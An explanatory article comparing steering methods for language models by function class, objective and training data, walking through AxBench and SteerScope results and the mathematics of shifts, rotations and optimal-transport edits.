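# Comparing steering methods for language models: function class, objective and training data

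## What is a steering method, and which choices define one?

Steering a language model means changing how it behaves, usually by adding or suppressing one concept or trait, without replacing the model. Engineers can do this by changing the prompt, the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), or its weights (the numbers set by training). Many authors use "steering" only for changes to activations, but comparisons tend to include all three approaches because they are used for the same purposes, such as making answers more truthful or bringing a topic into a conversation.

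In the best-known demonstration of steering, researchers at the AI company Anthropic turned up one internal feature of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, a pattern that becomes active when the model processes text or pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. The public could talk to the altered model for 24 hours in May 2024. Most of its answers mentioned the bridge, even when it was irrelevant. In one example from *Golden Gate Claude*, the page that announced the demonstration, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars.

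Researchers usually set a harder task, in which the response should mention the bridge and still answer the question. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same concept as its example and describes two common failures, leaving out the concept and ignoring the instruction. If a user asks for a bread recipe, a good recipe that never mentions the bridge fails in the first way, and a page about suspension cables fails in the second.

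### What happens inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. In GPT-2-XL, an older open model, an activation has 1,600 numbers.

Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. Part of that computation, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The running total is called the *residual stream*. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) likens it to the intermediate memory of a program. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's final activation into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all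 the layers is a *forward pass*. The model then picks a next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An edit to the residual stream at layer 20 affects every layer above it. It also affects later tokens through attention, so editing the residual stream only at the tokens of the user's question can change the whole answer.

Most methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space and the concept's intensity as the distance along that direction. This would explain why the edit produces a bridge and not gibberish. The hypothesis is contested, and Wehner and colleagues list rival proposals in which concepts lie on circles or curved surfaces. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) defends only the weaker claim that approximately linear structure is common and stable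 enough for edits to work in practice. Steering by adding a vector requires only this, although a method that assumes a straight line will miss any part of a concept that does not lie on one.

### The edit as a function

An *intervention* is a function that replaces an activation with an edited one during the forward pass. *ReFT* (2024), the paper that introduced representation fine-tuning, defines it by three components: the function $\Phi$, the set $P$ of token positions where it applies, and the layer $l$. The model runs as usual up to layer $l$, and then

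$$h_p^{(l)} \leftarrow \Phi\big(h_p^{(l)}\big) \quad \text{for every position } p \text{ in } P,$$

where $h_p^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $p$ at layer $l$. Activations at all other positions stay as they were, and the remaining layers carry on from the edited values. Papers often shorten the whole operation to $h \leftarrow \Phi(h)$.

The simplest case is a *steering vector*, a fixed direction $v$ that the intervention multiplies by a strength $\alpha$ and adds:

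$$\Phi(h) = h + \alpha v.$$

In an invented model with only three numbers per activation, if $h = (0.5, -1, 2)$, the bridge direction is $v = (0, 1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 3$, the edited activation is $(0.5, 2, 2)$, which differs from $h$ only in the second number. Real directions spread over hundreds or thousands of numbers, which is one reason nobody writes them by hand.

### Three choices

The **function class** is the set of edits a method can express. A fixed vector shifts every activation the same way, whatever the text is about. A low-rank map, which works within a few chosen dimensions, can shift different activations differently. A change to the weights alters the computation that produces the activations.

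**Objective.** Something has to pick one edit out of the class, and that is the quantity the method optimises. The objective can vary while the edit stays the same, as Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, show. Five of the methods they test steer in an identical way, by adding one vector times a strength. They differ in how they find the vector. For the bridge, the recipes would be:

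- *Difference of means* takes the average activation on texts about the bridge and subtracts the average on texts without it.
- *Principal component analysis* (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations on bridge texts vary most.
- *Linear artificial tomography* (LAT) pairs activations at random, rescales each difference to length one and takes the direction along which those differences vary most.
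- A *linear probe* trains a classifier to tell tokens of bridge texts from other tokens, and reuses the classifier's weights as the vector.
- A *supervised steering vector* adds a vector during training and adjusts it until the example responses about the bridge become as probable as possible.

Of these recipes, only the supervised steering vector is trained using the model's output under the edit. The others find a direction that describes or separates activations, and later tests must check whether adding it makes the model mention the bridge. The supervised vector's objective is the *language-modelling loss*, the negative log-likelihood of example responses that show the concept. Other trained methods use a *preference loss*, which is minimised by raising the likelihood of a response that mentions the bridge relative to one that doesn't.

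Methods also differ in their training data. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, need only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Wu and colleagues use 144 examples per concept. A separate language model writes the 72 positive responses, which work the concept into an answer. The model under study writes the 72 negative responses by answering other instructions normally, and all concepts share these negative responses.

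In this design, the positive and negative texts for the bridge answer different instructions, and different models wrote them, so a difference of means can include those differences as well as the bridge. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, remove much of this problem with *contrastive pairs*, in which two responses answer the same instruction and only one shows the concept. Wehner and colleagues also prefer pairs for this reason, but note that they can be harder to obtain.

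### Two settings that blur comparisons

Strength is the more obvious of the two. With a small $\alpha$, the model never mentions the bridge, and with a large one, it talks about the bridge instead of giving the bread recipe. A method can therefore look weak or destructive because someone tested it at the wrong strength. Experimenters also can't use the same number for every method, since the units differ. On the open model Gemma-2-2B, Yang and colleagues found that the best single strength was 0.8 for the difference of means and 14 for RePS, an intervention trained with a preference loss.

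Studies handle steering strength in different ways. Wu and colleagues use half of the test instructions to choose a strength for each concept and report results on the other half. Yang and colleagues also trace how each method behaves across a range of strengths. Bao and colleagues train the strength together with the direction, so the objective determines both.

Position means the layer and the tokens that receive the edit. Turner and colleagues add their vector at a chosen place in the sequence. Most later steering vectors act on every token, in the prompt and in the response as the model writes it. The *ReFT* paper edits a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt and does not edit the response. If its method beats an ordinary steering vector, the cause may be the richer function or the smaller number of edited tokens, and a comparison that changes both cannot show which.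 Bao and colleagues separate the two by training a plain steering vector that acts only on a few prompt tokens.

### The main families

The table sorts the main families by the three choices. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features, each with its own direction. Anthropic's bridge feature came from an SAE. *LoRA* fine-tunes a model by adding a trainable low-rank matrix to a frozen weight matrix. *LoReFT*, the main method of the *ReFT* paper, changes activations only within a low-dimensional subspace.

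| Family | Function class | Objective | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text before the instruction, which changes activations indirectly | None: a person or another model writes the text | A description of the concept |
| Difference of means and relatives (PCA, LAT, linear probe) | Add a fixed vector | A statistic of the activations, or a classifier's loss | Texts with the concept and, except for PCA, texts without it |
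| SAE features | Add a fixed vector from the dictionary, or hold a feature at a set value | Accurate reconstruction of activations from few features | A large body of unlabelled text, then labels to find the right feature |
| Trained steering vectors | Add a fixed vector | Language-modelling loss or preference loss | Responses with the concept; a preference loss also needs responses without it |
| LoReFT | Rewrite the activation within a small subspace | Language-modelling loss | Responses with the concept |
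| LoRA | Add a low-rank matrix to a weight matrix | Usually language-modelling loss | Responses with the concept |
| Full fine-tuning | Change any weight | Usually language-modelling loss | Responses with the concept |
| Context-dependent edits | Vary the strength or direction with the current activation | Activation statistics or training, depending on the method | Usually contrastive pairs |
| Networks that generate edits | Apply an edit that a second network computes from a description | Training of the second network, once for many concepts | Descriptions and example texts for many concepts |

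The last two families are the newest. Yang and colleagues, who test 23 methods, include several of each. PSR pairs a learned direction with a gate that sets the strength separately for each token, so the push towards the bridge can be strong at one word and weak at the next. ODESteer moves the activation in several small steps and recomputes the direction as it goes. HyperSteer generates a steering vector from the model's activations and a phrase such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge". FLAS has a similar purpose, but its network produces a field of movements through activation space instead of a single vector.

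Editing activations and editing weights are less distinct than they appear in the table. Wehner and colleagues point out that adding a steering vector to a feed-forward layer's output has the same effect as adding it to the layer's bias, which is a weight. The *ReFT* paper describes a simplified variant of LoReFT as LoRA applied directly to activations. LoRA itself cannot act on the residual stream, because the stream has no weights to modify.

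### Where the families came from

The idea of steering is older than large language models. Researchers working on image generators found that moving a picture's internal code along one direction could add a smile. In 2017, a team found a single unit in a text model that controlled the sentiment of its output. In 2020, the Plug-and-Play Language Model used a separate classifier to shift activations towards an attribute. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find vectors that made a frozen model produce particular sentences, but they had to run a new search for each vector.

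In August 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced *activation addition*, which does not need the search. It records the activations for two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set from the other, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result to the residual stream. Steering a model towards the bridge this way would need little more than a prompt about the bridge and a neutral one. Li and colleagues independently developed *inference-time intervention*, which uses linear probes to find attention heads whose activations differ between true and false statements, then shifts those activations in the direction associated with true statements.

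Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider area in *Representation Engineering* (October 2023). They presented it as a way to make AI systems more transparent, drew on cognitive neuroscience, and applied it to traits including honesty and power-seeking. One of their methods trains a LoRA module to reproduce the activations that a steering vector would cause, so the later division between steering vectors and fine-tuning was never strict.

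Representation fine-tuning followed in April 2024. It grew out of experiments on how models work, in which researchers ran a model on two inputs and inserted part of an activation from one run into the other to see whether that part carried a given concept. LoReFT also inserts values into part of an activation, but learns those values from examples. The ReFT paper tested it on reasoning and instruction-following tasks as a substitute for LoRA that trains fewer parameters. Wu and colleagues then applied the approach to single concepts with ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

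### How two surveys classify the methods

Wehner and colleagues reviewed more than 130 papers and describe each method as a pipeline. The first stage identifies how the model represents a concept, and they distinguish three ways to do it:

- *Input reading* feeds in texts related to the concept and computes a direction from the resulting activations, as the difference of means does.
- *Output optimisation* scores the model's outputs and adjusts the edit to raise the score, which covers LoReFT and trained steering vectors.
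- *Unsupervised feature learning* finds many features first and asks afterwards which one stands for the bridge, as with an SAE.

The first stage can produce a vector, a matrix or both, which a second stage uses to modify activations or weights. The first stage combines the choices of objective and data, and the rest of the pipeline determines the function class and the position. The survey excludes prompting, and also methods that act only when the model selects its next token, because neither edits an internal representation.

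Ostermann and colleagues compare methods by what a user gets from them, and argue that steering is a form of model adaptation, like prompting and fine-tuning. They liken fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing the starting point and steering to deflecting the path. They rate all these methods on eight criteria: reliability, generalisation, specificity, compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability, usability and reversibility. They divide steering into difference-based, optimisation-based and dictionary-based methods, the last meaning SAEs. They rate all three groups as specific and easy to reverse, and the dictionary group as needing a lot of data and computation. The ratings summarise earlier papers, many of which tested one method at a time, and Ostermann and colleagues call them indicative. Steering is reversible because removing the vector restores the original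 model. Specificity has to be measured, because steering can also affect unrelated answers, as when a steered model mentions a bridge in most of them.

Papers also define *optimisation-free* differently. Yang and colleagues count SAE features as optimisation-free and the linear probe as optimised. Wehner and colleagues count neither as optimisation-free, because both the SAE's dictionary and the probe are trained. For comparing objectives, it is more useful to define a method as optimisation-free if it does not train on the steered model's output. Both methods are optimisation-free by that definition.

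## How are steering methods compared, and what do the scores mean?

Early tests of steering covered a few methods on small tasks, which made it hard to tell whether one method was better than another. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering vectors, prompting and fine-tuning on the same test. Yang and colleagues released SteerScope in October 2026. It reuses AxBench's concepts and most of its scoring, and also measures what else changes when a method steers the model.

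### How AxBench tests a method

The concepts in AxBench are descriptions of SAE features. Language models wrote most of these descriptions, which the website Neuronpedia publishes for GemmaScope, a set of open SAEs for the Gemma-2 models. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Some name a clear topic, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment", while others are vague, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities". About two-thirds suit ordinary text, and the rest code or mathematics.

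For each concept, the test runs as follows:

1. The method learns from the 144 synthetic examples described earlier. Some methods use only the positive half. The instructions in these examples are general questions, Python tasks and school mathematics problems.
2. The researchers draw ten new instructions from AlpacaEval, a separate collection of user requests.
3. The steered model answers each instruction at 14 different strengths, in at most 128 tokens.
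4. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rates every answer.
5. Five of the instructions decide which strength is best for this concept. The answers to the other five, at that strength, give the method's score.

Prompting and fine-tuning have no steering strength to choose, so the judge rates one answer to each test instruction. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes a short text telling the model to include the concept even where it seems out of place, and the researchers put that text before the user's question.

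The 14 strength settings run from 0.2 to 5. The researchers multiply each setting by the highest activation they found for the concept along that vector, which puts different vectors on a comparable scale. Testing on separate instructions keeps a lucky choice of strength from inflating a method's score. Still, five answers are few for choosing among 14 settings, and a poor choice lowers a steering vector's score, a risk that prompting doesn't have.

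### From three ratings to one score

The judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept (how well it incorporates the concept), instruction (whether it relates to the request) and fluency (how natural the language is). Wu and colleagues use a separate prompt for each rating. When they tried a single prompt, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected words about the concept and the question.

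The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings $C$, $I$ and $F$:

$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}, \qquad O = 0 \text{ if any rating is } 0.$$

In one of the paper's examples, Gemma-2-9B was prompted to explain natural selection and to include the concept of positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. It compared natural selection to an artist revealing the beauty of a sculpture. The judge gave 1 for concept, 2 for instruction and 2 for fluency, so the overall score, which is the harmonic mean, was $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$. An ordinary average would have been 1.67. If the judge had found no positive sentiment and given 0 for concept, the ordinary average would have been 1.33 and the harmonic mean 0.

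Each of the three ratings has only three possible values, so an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. If a model averages 0.5, at least half of its answers must have failed completely on at least one rating, so the model cannot be doing a mediocre job every time.

The benchmark scores each answer before averaging, which also affects the result. Suppose a model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge is asked twice for a bread recipe. It writes one fluent page about the bridge that ignores the request, and one fluent recipe that never mentions the bridge. Its average ratings are 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency. Combining those averages would give 1.2, but the model scores 0 because each answer scores 0.

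The judge's prompt limits the instruction rating to whether the answer is on topic, regardless of how coherent or informative it is. A bread recipe with the wrong amount of yeast can therefore get full marks. A high overall score means that the answer is fluent, stays on topic and contains the concept, but not that it is correct.

### The original results

The table gives the average overall scores that Wu and colleagues reported. The last column gives scores from a separate test of how well each method detects a concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

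| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
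| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.912 |

At layer 20 of the 9B model, prompting scored 1.075, LoReFT 0.777, ReFT-r1 0.630, the difference of means 0.322 and SAE features 0.191. An answer that avoids a zero scores at least 1, so at most 32% of the answers steered with the difference of means avoided one, and at most 19% of those steered with SAE features. With prompting, more than half of the answers must have avoided one.

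LoReFT matched prompting on the 2B model but fell behind on the 9B model, because prompting improved a great deal with size and LoReFT only slightly. This is unsurprising, since larger models are better at following written instructions, including instructions to mention a concept. The ranking on one model size may therefore not carry over to another.

Prompting doesn't act on a layer, but its score on the 2B model still differs by 0.033 between the two columns. Each column uses its own 500 concepts, and the model samples its answers at random, so gaps of about this size are weak evidence that one method is better. Most of the gaps between families are much larger. The ranking is less reliable for any single concept. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the difference of means scored well above SAE features on average, but its win rate against them was 64.3%, counting ties as half a win.

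Wu and colleagues chose the training settings for LoReFT and LoRA, such as the learning rate, by how well the result steered. To save computation, they chose the settings for the trained vectors (ReFT-r1, the linear probe and the supervised steering vector) by how well the result detected concepts. This put the trained vectors at a disadvantage, and they may be able to steer better than the table shows.

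### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

The detection test uses passages with and without the concept. For most methods, the researchers take the dot product $h \cdot w$ of each token's activation $h$ and the method's direction $w$, then combine the token scores into one score for the passage. The result is the AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it. Some of the passages without the concept are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in another sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, such a passage could use "bridge" to mean the card game.

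The difference of means (0.942), the linear probe (0.940) and ReFT-r1 (0.938) scored highest at recognising concepts, and Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Their steering scores, averaged over the four columns, were 0.239, 0.098 and 0.543 respectively, so a direction that recognises a concept well can still be nearly useless for making the model produce it.

A small invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the concept raises the first by 1, and some unrelated property of the text, $n$, raises both:

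$$h = (c + n,\; n), \qquad c = 1 \text{ with the concept and } 0 \text{ without}.$$

The best detector is $w = (1, -1)$, because $h \cdot w = c$ and the unrelated property cancels out. But adding $w$ to an activation also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$ if $n$ is the same on average in both sets of texts. It is a noisier detector, but adding it changes the activation exactly as the concept does. Training rewards a classifier for cancelling noise, even when the resulting weights make a poor steering vector.

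Even among SAE features alone, better detection did not bring better steering. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

A method can also get a high detection score by finding telltale words, which tend to appear in texts that a language model writes on request. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model's activations, reached 0.914. Detection scores are therefore weak evidence for choosing a steering method.

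### What SteerScope adds

A model can score well on AxBench and still be worse at arithmetic, more biased or easier to prompt into giving harmful answers, because AxBench's three ratings don't measure these changes. Yang and colleagues designed SteerScope to detect them. They test 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models, and methods that edit a single layer do so at layer 20. Eight are optimisation-free by the paper's definition, nine learn an intervention for each concept, and two use a second network to generate the edit. The other four are two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. As a control, they also compute a difference of means after shuffling the labels, which should not steer towards any particular concept.

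SteerScope has 15 metrics. *Concept expression* is the judge's concept rating. Eleven metrics measure side effects:

| Metric | What it measures | Concepts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction relevance | Judge's rating of whether the answer addresses the request | 500 |
| Fluency | Judge's rating of the language | 500 |
| MMLU | Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions | 500 |
| TruthfulQA | Accuracy on two-choice questions about truthfulness | 500 |
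| BBQ, ambiguous | Social bias when the text does not settle the answer | 500 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Social bias when the text does settle it | 500 |
| SuperGLUE | Performance on eight language-understanding tasks | 50 |
| MATH | Accuracy on the easiest level of a mathematics test | 50 |
| IFEval | Obedience to instructions that a program can check | 50 |
| JailbreakBench, attack success | Share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer | 50 |
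| JailbreakBench, false refusal | Share of harmless requests that the model refuses | 50 |

The remaining three measures use AxBench's overall score. *Cross-lingual retention* is the gain from steering in four other languages divided by the gain in English. *Sample efficiency* is the share of the full gain that a method keeps when it is trained on fewer examples. *Sample sensitivity* is how much the gain varies across different training sets of the same size.

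To measure side effects, Yang and colleagues run each test on the model while steering it towards a concept. For example, the model might answer knowledge questions with the bridge vector switched on. They repeat this at every strength in a method's range, 14 settings in most cases, and draw a curve with concept expression on one axis and side effects on the other. Prompting, LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning each appear as one point because the study runs them at a single setting.

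These curves show which method reaches a given level of concept expression with less damage. In this comparison, no activation method increased concept expression beyond what prompting achieved without also causing more side effects overall.

### How the composite side effect works

"Side effects overall" is one number that combines the eleven metrics. For metric $j$ and strength $\alpha$, let $x_j(\alpha)$ be the steered model's result and $x_j(0)$ the result with the strength at zero. When a higher result is better, the degradation is

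$$d_j(\alpha) = \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}.$$

For metrics where a lower result is better, such as attack success, the two terms in the numerator swap places. The divisor $s_j$ is the length of the scale, which is 2 for the judge's two ratings and 1 for everything else. Yang and colleagues average each degradation over its concepts to get $D_j(\alpha)$, and the composite is the plain average

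$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} D_j(\alpha).$$

Suppose steering lowers fluency from 1.9 to 1.5, lowers MMLU accuracy from 0.60 to 0.55, raises attack success from 0.10 to 0.25 and lowers false refusals from 0.08 to 0.05. The degradations are 0.20, 0.05, 0.15 and −0.03. If the other seven metrics stay the same, the composite is $0.37/11$, or about 0.034. This looks small even though the model has become much easier to misuse, because averaging over eleven metrics dilutes a serious problem in one of them, and an improvement in another can cancel it.

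Even with equal weights, some metrics influence the overall score more than others. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions and half of two-option questions right, so even a badly damaged model can lose only some of the available points on MMLU or TruthfulQA, while its fluency score can fall from 2 to 0. A model that produces gibberish might also look safer, because it would give few usable answers to harmful requests. Yang and colleagues address the choice of weights by repeating the comparison with a million random sets of weights. They also publish each metric separately, which is more useful to readers concerned about one particular harm.

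SteerScope's overall scores are not interchangeable with AxBench's. AxBench chooses a steering strength for each concept on one set of instructions and tests it on another. For its language and data metrics, SteerScope chooses one strength per method for all concepts, using the English test instructions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate scores at the chosen strength. The training examples also differ, because SteerScope uses contrastive pairs.

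### Can a language model judge the answers?

Both benchmarks depend on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Yang and colleagues report a human check from AxBench, in which five people each rated 30 steered answers from six methods. The correlation was 0.57 between people and 0.58 between GPT-4o-mini and people, so the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. That agreement is only moderate, so a single rating of one answer is weak evidence. AxBench's averages are taken over 2,500 test answers per method in each column, so random errors should largely cancel.

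*MetaSteer* (2026), which proposes another steering method, includes a similar check. One postgraduate student rated 50 outputs, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini was about 0.70, where 1 is perfect. With only one rater, the check cannot measure how much people disagree with each other.

Errors that favour one method would not cancel out, and neither check is large enough to rule them out. The measures of agreement would also stay the same if the judge consistently rated too high, and this bias can change the overall score a lot because the score is a harmonic mean. For example, if the judge rates a response 1 for mentioning the bridge where a person would rate it 0, ratings of 0, 2 and 2 become 1, 2 and 2, and the overall score rises from 0 to 1.5.

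*MetaSteer* also warns that steering studies often use the same model to write texts and judge them. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and the steering prompts and then rated the results, so it may have favoured methods that reproduce its style. SteerScope reduces this risk by having DeepSeek-V3.2 write the examples and prompts.

Prompting also leads on a test that doesn't use this kind of rating. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) steered models to judge how similar things are in either size or kind, and compared the results with people's judgments. Prompting did best at both steering the model and matching people. The task is narrow, but the result supports the same ranking.

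### Short answers, SAE labels and two models

A limit of 128 tokens allows roughly a hundred words, so many answers stop mid-sentence, and the judge's prompts refer to them as fragments. In a longer answer, a vector that acts on every new token might cause repetition, and the effect of an edit to the prompt alone might fade. The overall score would not reflect either problem. SteerScope allows up to 1,024 tokens for mathematics and IFEval, so it can detect some damage in longer outputs, but it does not measure whether the concept persists.

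The choice of concepts also affects what the scores can show. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from SAE labels so that each one had a feature to test, but they note that the labels are biased towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. If a label describes its feature badly, the SAE loses points for failing to produce something the feature never represented. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains part of the low SAE scores. Few of the concepts resemble the traits that safety researchers usually want to change, such as honesty or a tendency to flatter. The main tests also measure only how well a method adds a concept, and a method that does this well may not be good at suppressing one.

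SteerScope reuses AxBench's concepts and models, so its agreement with AxBench is not independent confirmation. Both models are from the Gemma-2 family, which dates from 2024, and the larger has only 9 billion parameters. A difference between the two models at layer 20 may come from their size or from the depth of the edit, because that layer is about 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one.

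## What can each kind of edit do to an activation?

LoReFT scored more than twice as high as the difference of means on AxBench, but the two methods differ in their objective and the tokens they edit as well as in their function, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much the function contributed. We can work out mathematically what each function makes possible, and illustrate most of it with an invented model that has two numbers per activation.

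Suppose this model's activations average (1, 1) on texts that don't mention the Golden Gate Bridge and (3, 1) on texts that do. In both groups, each number has a variance of 1 and the two numbers have a covariance of 0.8, so a token with a high first number usually has a high second number too. On a plot, the groups form two slanted clouds of the same shape, side by side. The difference of means, (2, 0), serves as the bridge direction. The activation to edit is $h = (1.5, 0.6)$, from a text that doesn't mention the bridge.

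### Shifts, removals and rotations

**Adding a vector**, $\Phi(h) = h + \alpha v$, with $v = (2, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$, moves $h$ from (1.5, 0.6) to (3.5, 0.6). Every activation moves by the same amount, so the differences between tokens stay the same, but the edit can't adjust to what an activation already contains. For example, it moves a token at (3, 1), the average for bridge texts, to (5, 1), where bridge tokens are rare. A fixed shift also can't erase a concept, because setting the first number to zero requires a shift of −1.5 for $h$ and −3 for the token at (3, 1).

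**Removing a direction**, which researchers also call directional ablation, subtracts whatever component the activation has along a unit vector $s$:

$$\Phi(h) = h - (s \cdot h)\,s.$$

With $s = (1, 0)$, the result is (0, 0.6). Every activation now has 0 as its first number, so that number gives later layers no information. But texts without the bridge average 1 on that number in this model, so zero is not a neutral value.

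*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the subtracted term by a strength $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the edit removes half of the component along $s$, and at $\beta = 2$ it becomes a reflection, which reverses the component's sign and gives (−1.5, 0.6). No value of $\beta$ can add the bridge to an activation that has no component along $s$, because the edit only rescales the existing component.

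**Rotation** changes an activation's direction and keeps its length, which for $h$ is 1.62. Turning $h$ all the way onto the first axis gives (1.62, 0). This destroys the second number, and two activations of equal length become identical. Practical methods therefore turn activations only part of the way. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, use the formula

$$\Phi(h) = \|h\|\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|} + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,s\right),$$

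where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, and $t$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way). Here $\theta$ is 21.8°, and $t = 0.5$ gives (1.59, 0.31).

A rotation preserves the length of $h$, so it cannot move $h$ to the centre of the bridge cloud at (3, 1), which has a different length, 3.16. If a concept makes activations longer as well as changing their direction, a rotation can reproduce only the change in direction.

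### When a constant shift is the best map

A fixed vector is the simplest of these edits, but under one condition no other function can improve on it. The argument comes from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) applies it to steering. The goal is a map $T$ that gives the activations of texts without a concept the same distribution as those of texts with it, while moving them as little as possible. Movement is usually measured by the average squared distance, $\mathbb{E}\|T(h) - h\|^2$.

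In the two-cloud example, any map that does the job must move the mean by (2, 0). The average of squared distances can never be smaller than the squared length of the average move:

$$\mathbb{E}\|T(h) - h\|^2 \;\geq\; \big\|\mathbb{E}[T(h) - h]\big\|^2 = 2^2 = 4.$$

A constant shift by (2, 0) moves every activation a squared distance of 4. It maps the first cloud exactly onto the second because the two have the same shape. So it is the best map, and the covariance of 0.8 makes no difference as long as both clouds share it. A Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and covariance, which is why the result is usually stated for two Gaussians that differ only in their means.

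When the covariances differ, the best map between Gaussians also has to stretch or squeeze. For a single number with means $m_a$ and $m_b$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, it is

$$T(a) = m_b + \frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_a}(a - m_a),$$

which reduces to a shift if $\sigma_a = \sigma_b$. For whole activations with covariance matrices $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$, a matrix takes the place of the ratio:

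$$T(h) = m_b + M(h - m_a), \qquad M = \Sigma_a^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_a^{1/2}\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_a^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_a^{-1/2}.$$

Suppose the covariance on bridge texts were −0.8 instead of 0.8, so that the second cloud slants the other way. The activation (2, 2) is ordinary for a text without the bridge. A shift by (2, 0) sends it to (4, 2), but bridge texts would then rarely have both numbers above average. The optimal map sends it to (3.33, 1.33), which is as typical of bridge texts as (2, 2) is of texts without the bridge.

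Rodríguez and colleagues measured activations in Gemma-2-2B on toxic and non-toxic sentences and found that the two groups had different standard deviations, so the condition for a constant shift does not hold exactly in real models. Their method, Linear-AcT, fits a slope and an offset for each number in the activation. It sorts each group's values, pairs them by rank, and fits a line through the pairs.

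Linear-AcT handles each number separately, so it ignores covariances. In the example with opposite slants, each number has the same spread in both groups, so the method would return the plain shift by (2, 0). This simplification is practical because a few hundred sentences are too few to estimate a full covariance matrix reliably. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so the matrix has about 2.7 million distinct entries.

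The method also gives strength a natural scale, whereas the usual $\alpha$ has no value that marks a complete edit. The edit is $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda T(a)$, where $\lambda = 0$ leaves the activation unchanged and $\lambda = 1$ moves it fully to the target distribution.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested Linear-AcT on two models, using 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. It cut toxicity by a factor of up to 7.5 on Gemma-2-2B and 4.3 on Llama-3-8B, with little loss in general ability. The slopes may not account for all of the reduction, because the method also fits each layer's map after applying the maps of earlier layers, and it leaves values outside the observed range unchanged when suppressing a concept.

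"Optimal" here refers to activations, and the theory doesn't cover the text the model writes. The difference of means is close to optimal in this sense whenever the two sets of activations have similarly shaped distributions, but it scored far below prompting on AxBench.

### Erasing a concept with the least disturbance

Shifts, removals and Linear-AcT are *affine* edits, which have the form $\Phi(h) = Ah + b$ with a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$. An affine edit can scale or project an activation and mix its numbers. It can't follow a rule such as "act only above a threshold", because it applies the same $A$ and $b$ to every activation. For Gemma-2-2B, $A$ alone has 5.3 million entries, so researchers need some principle for choosing them.

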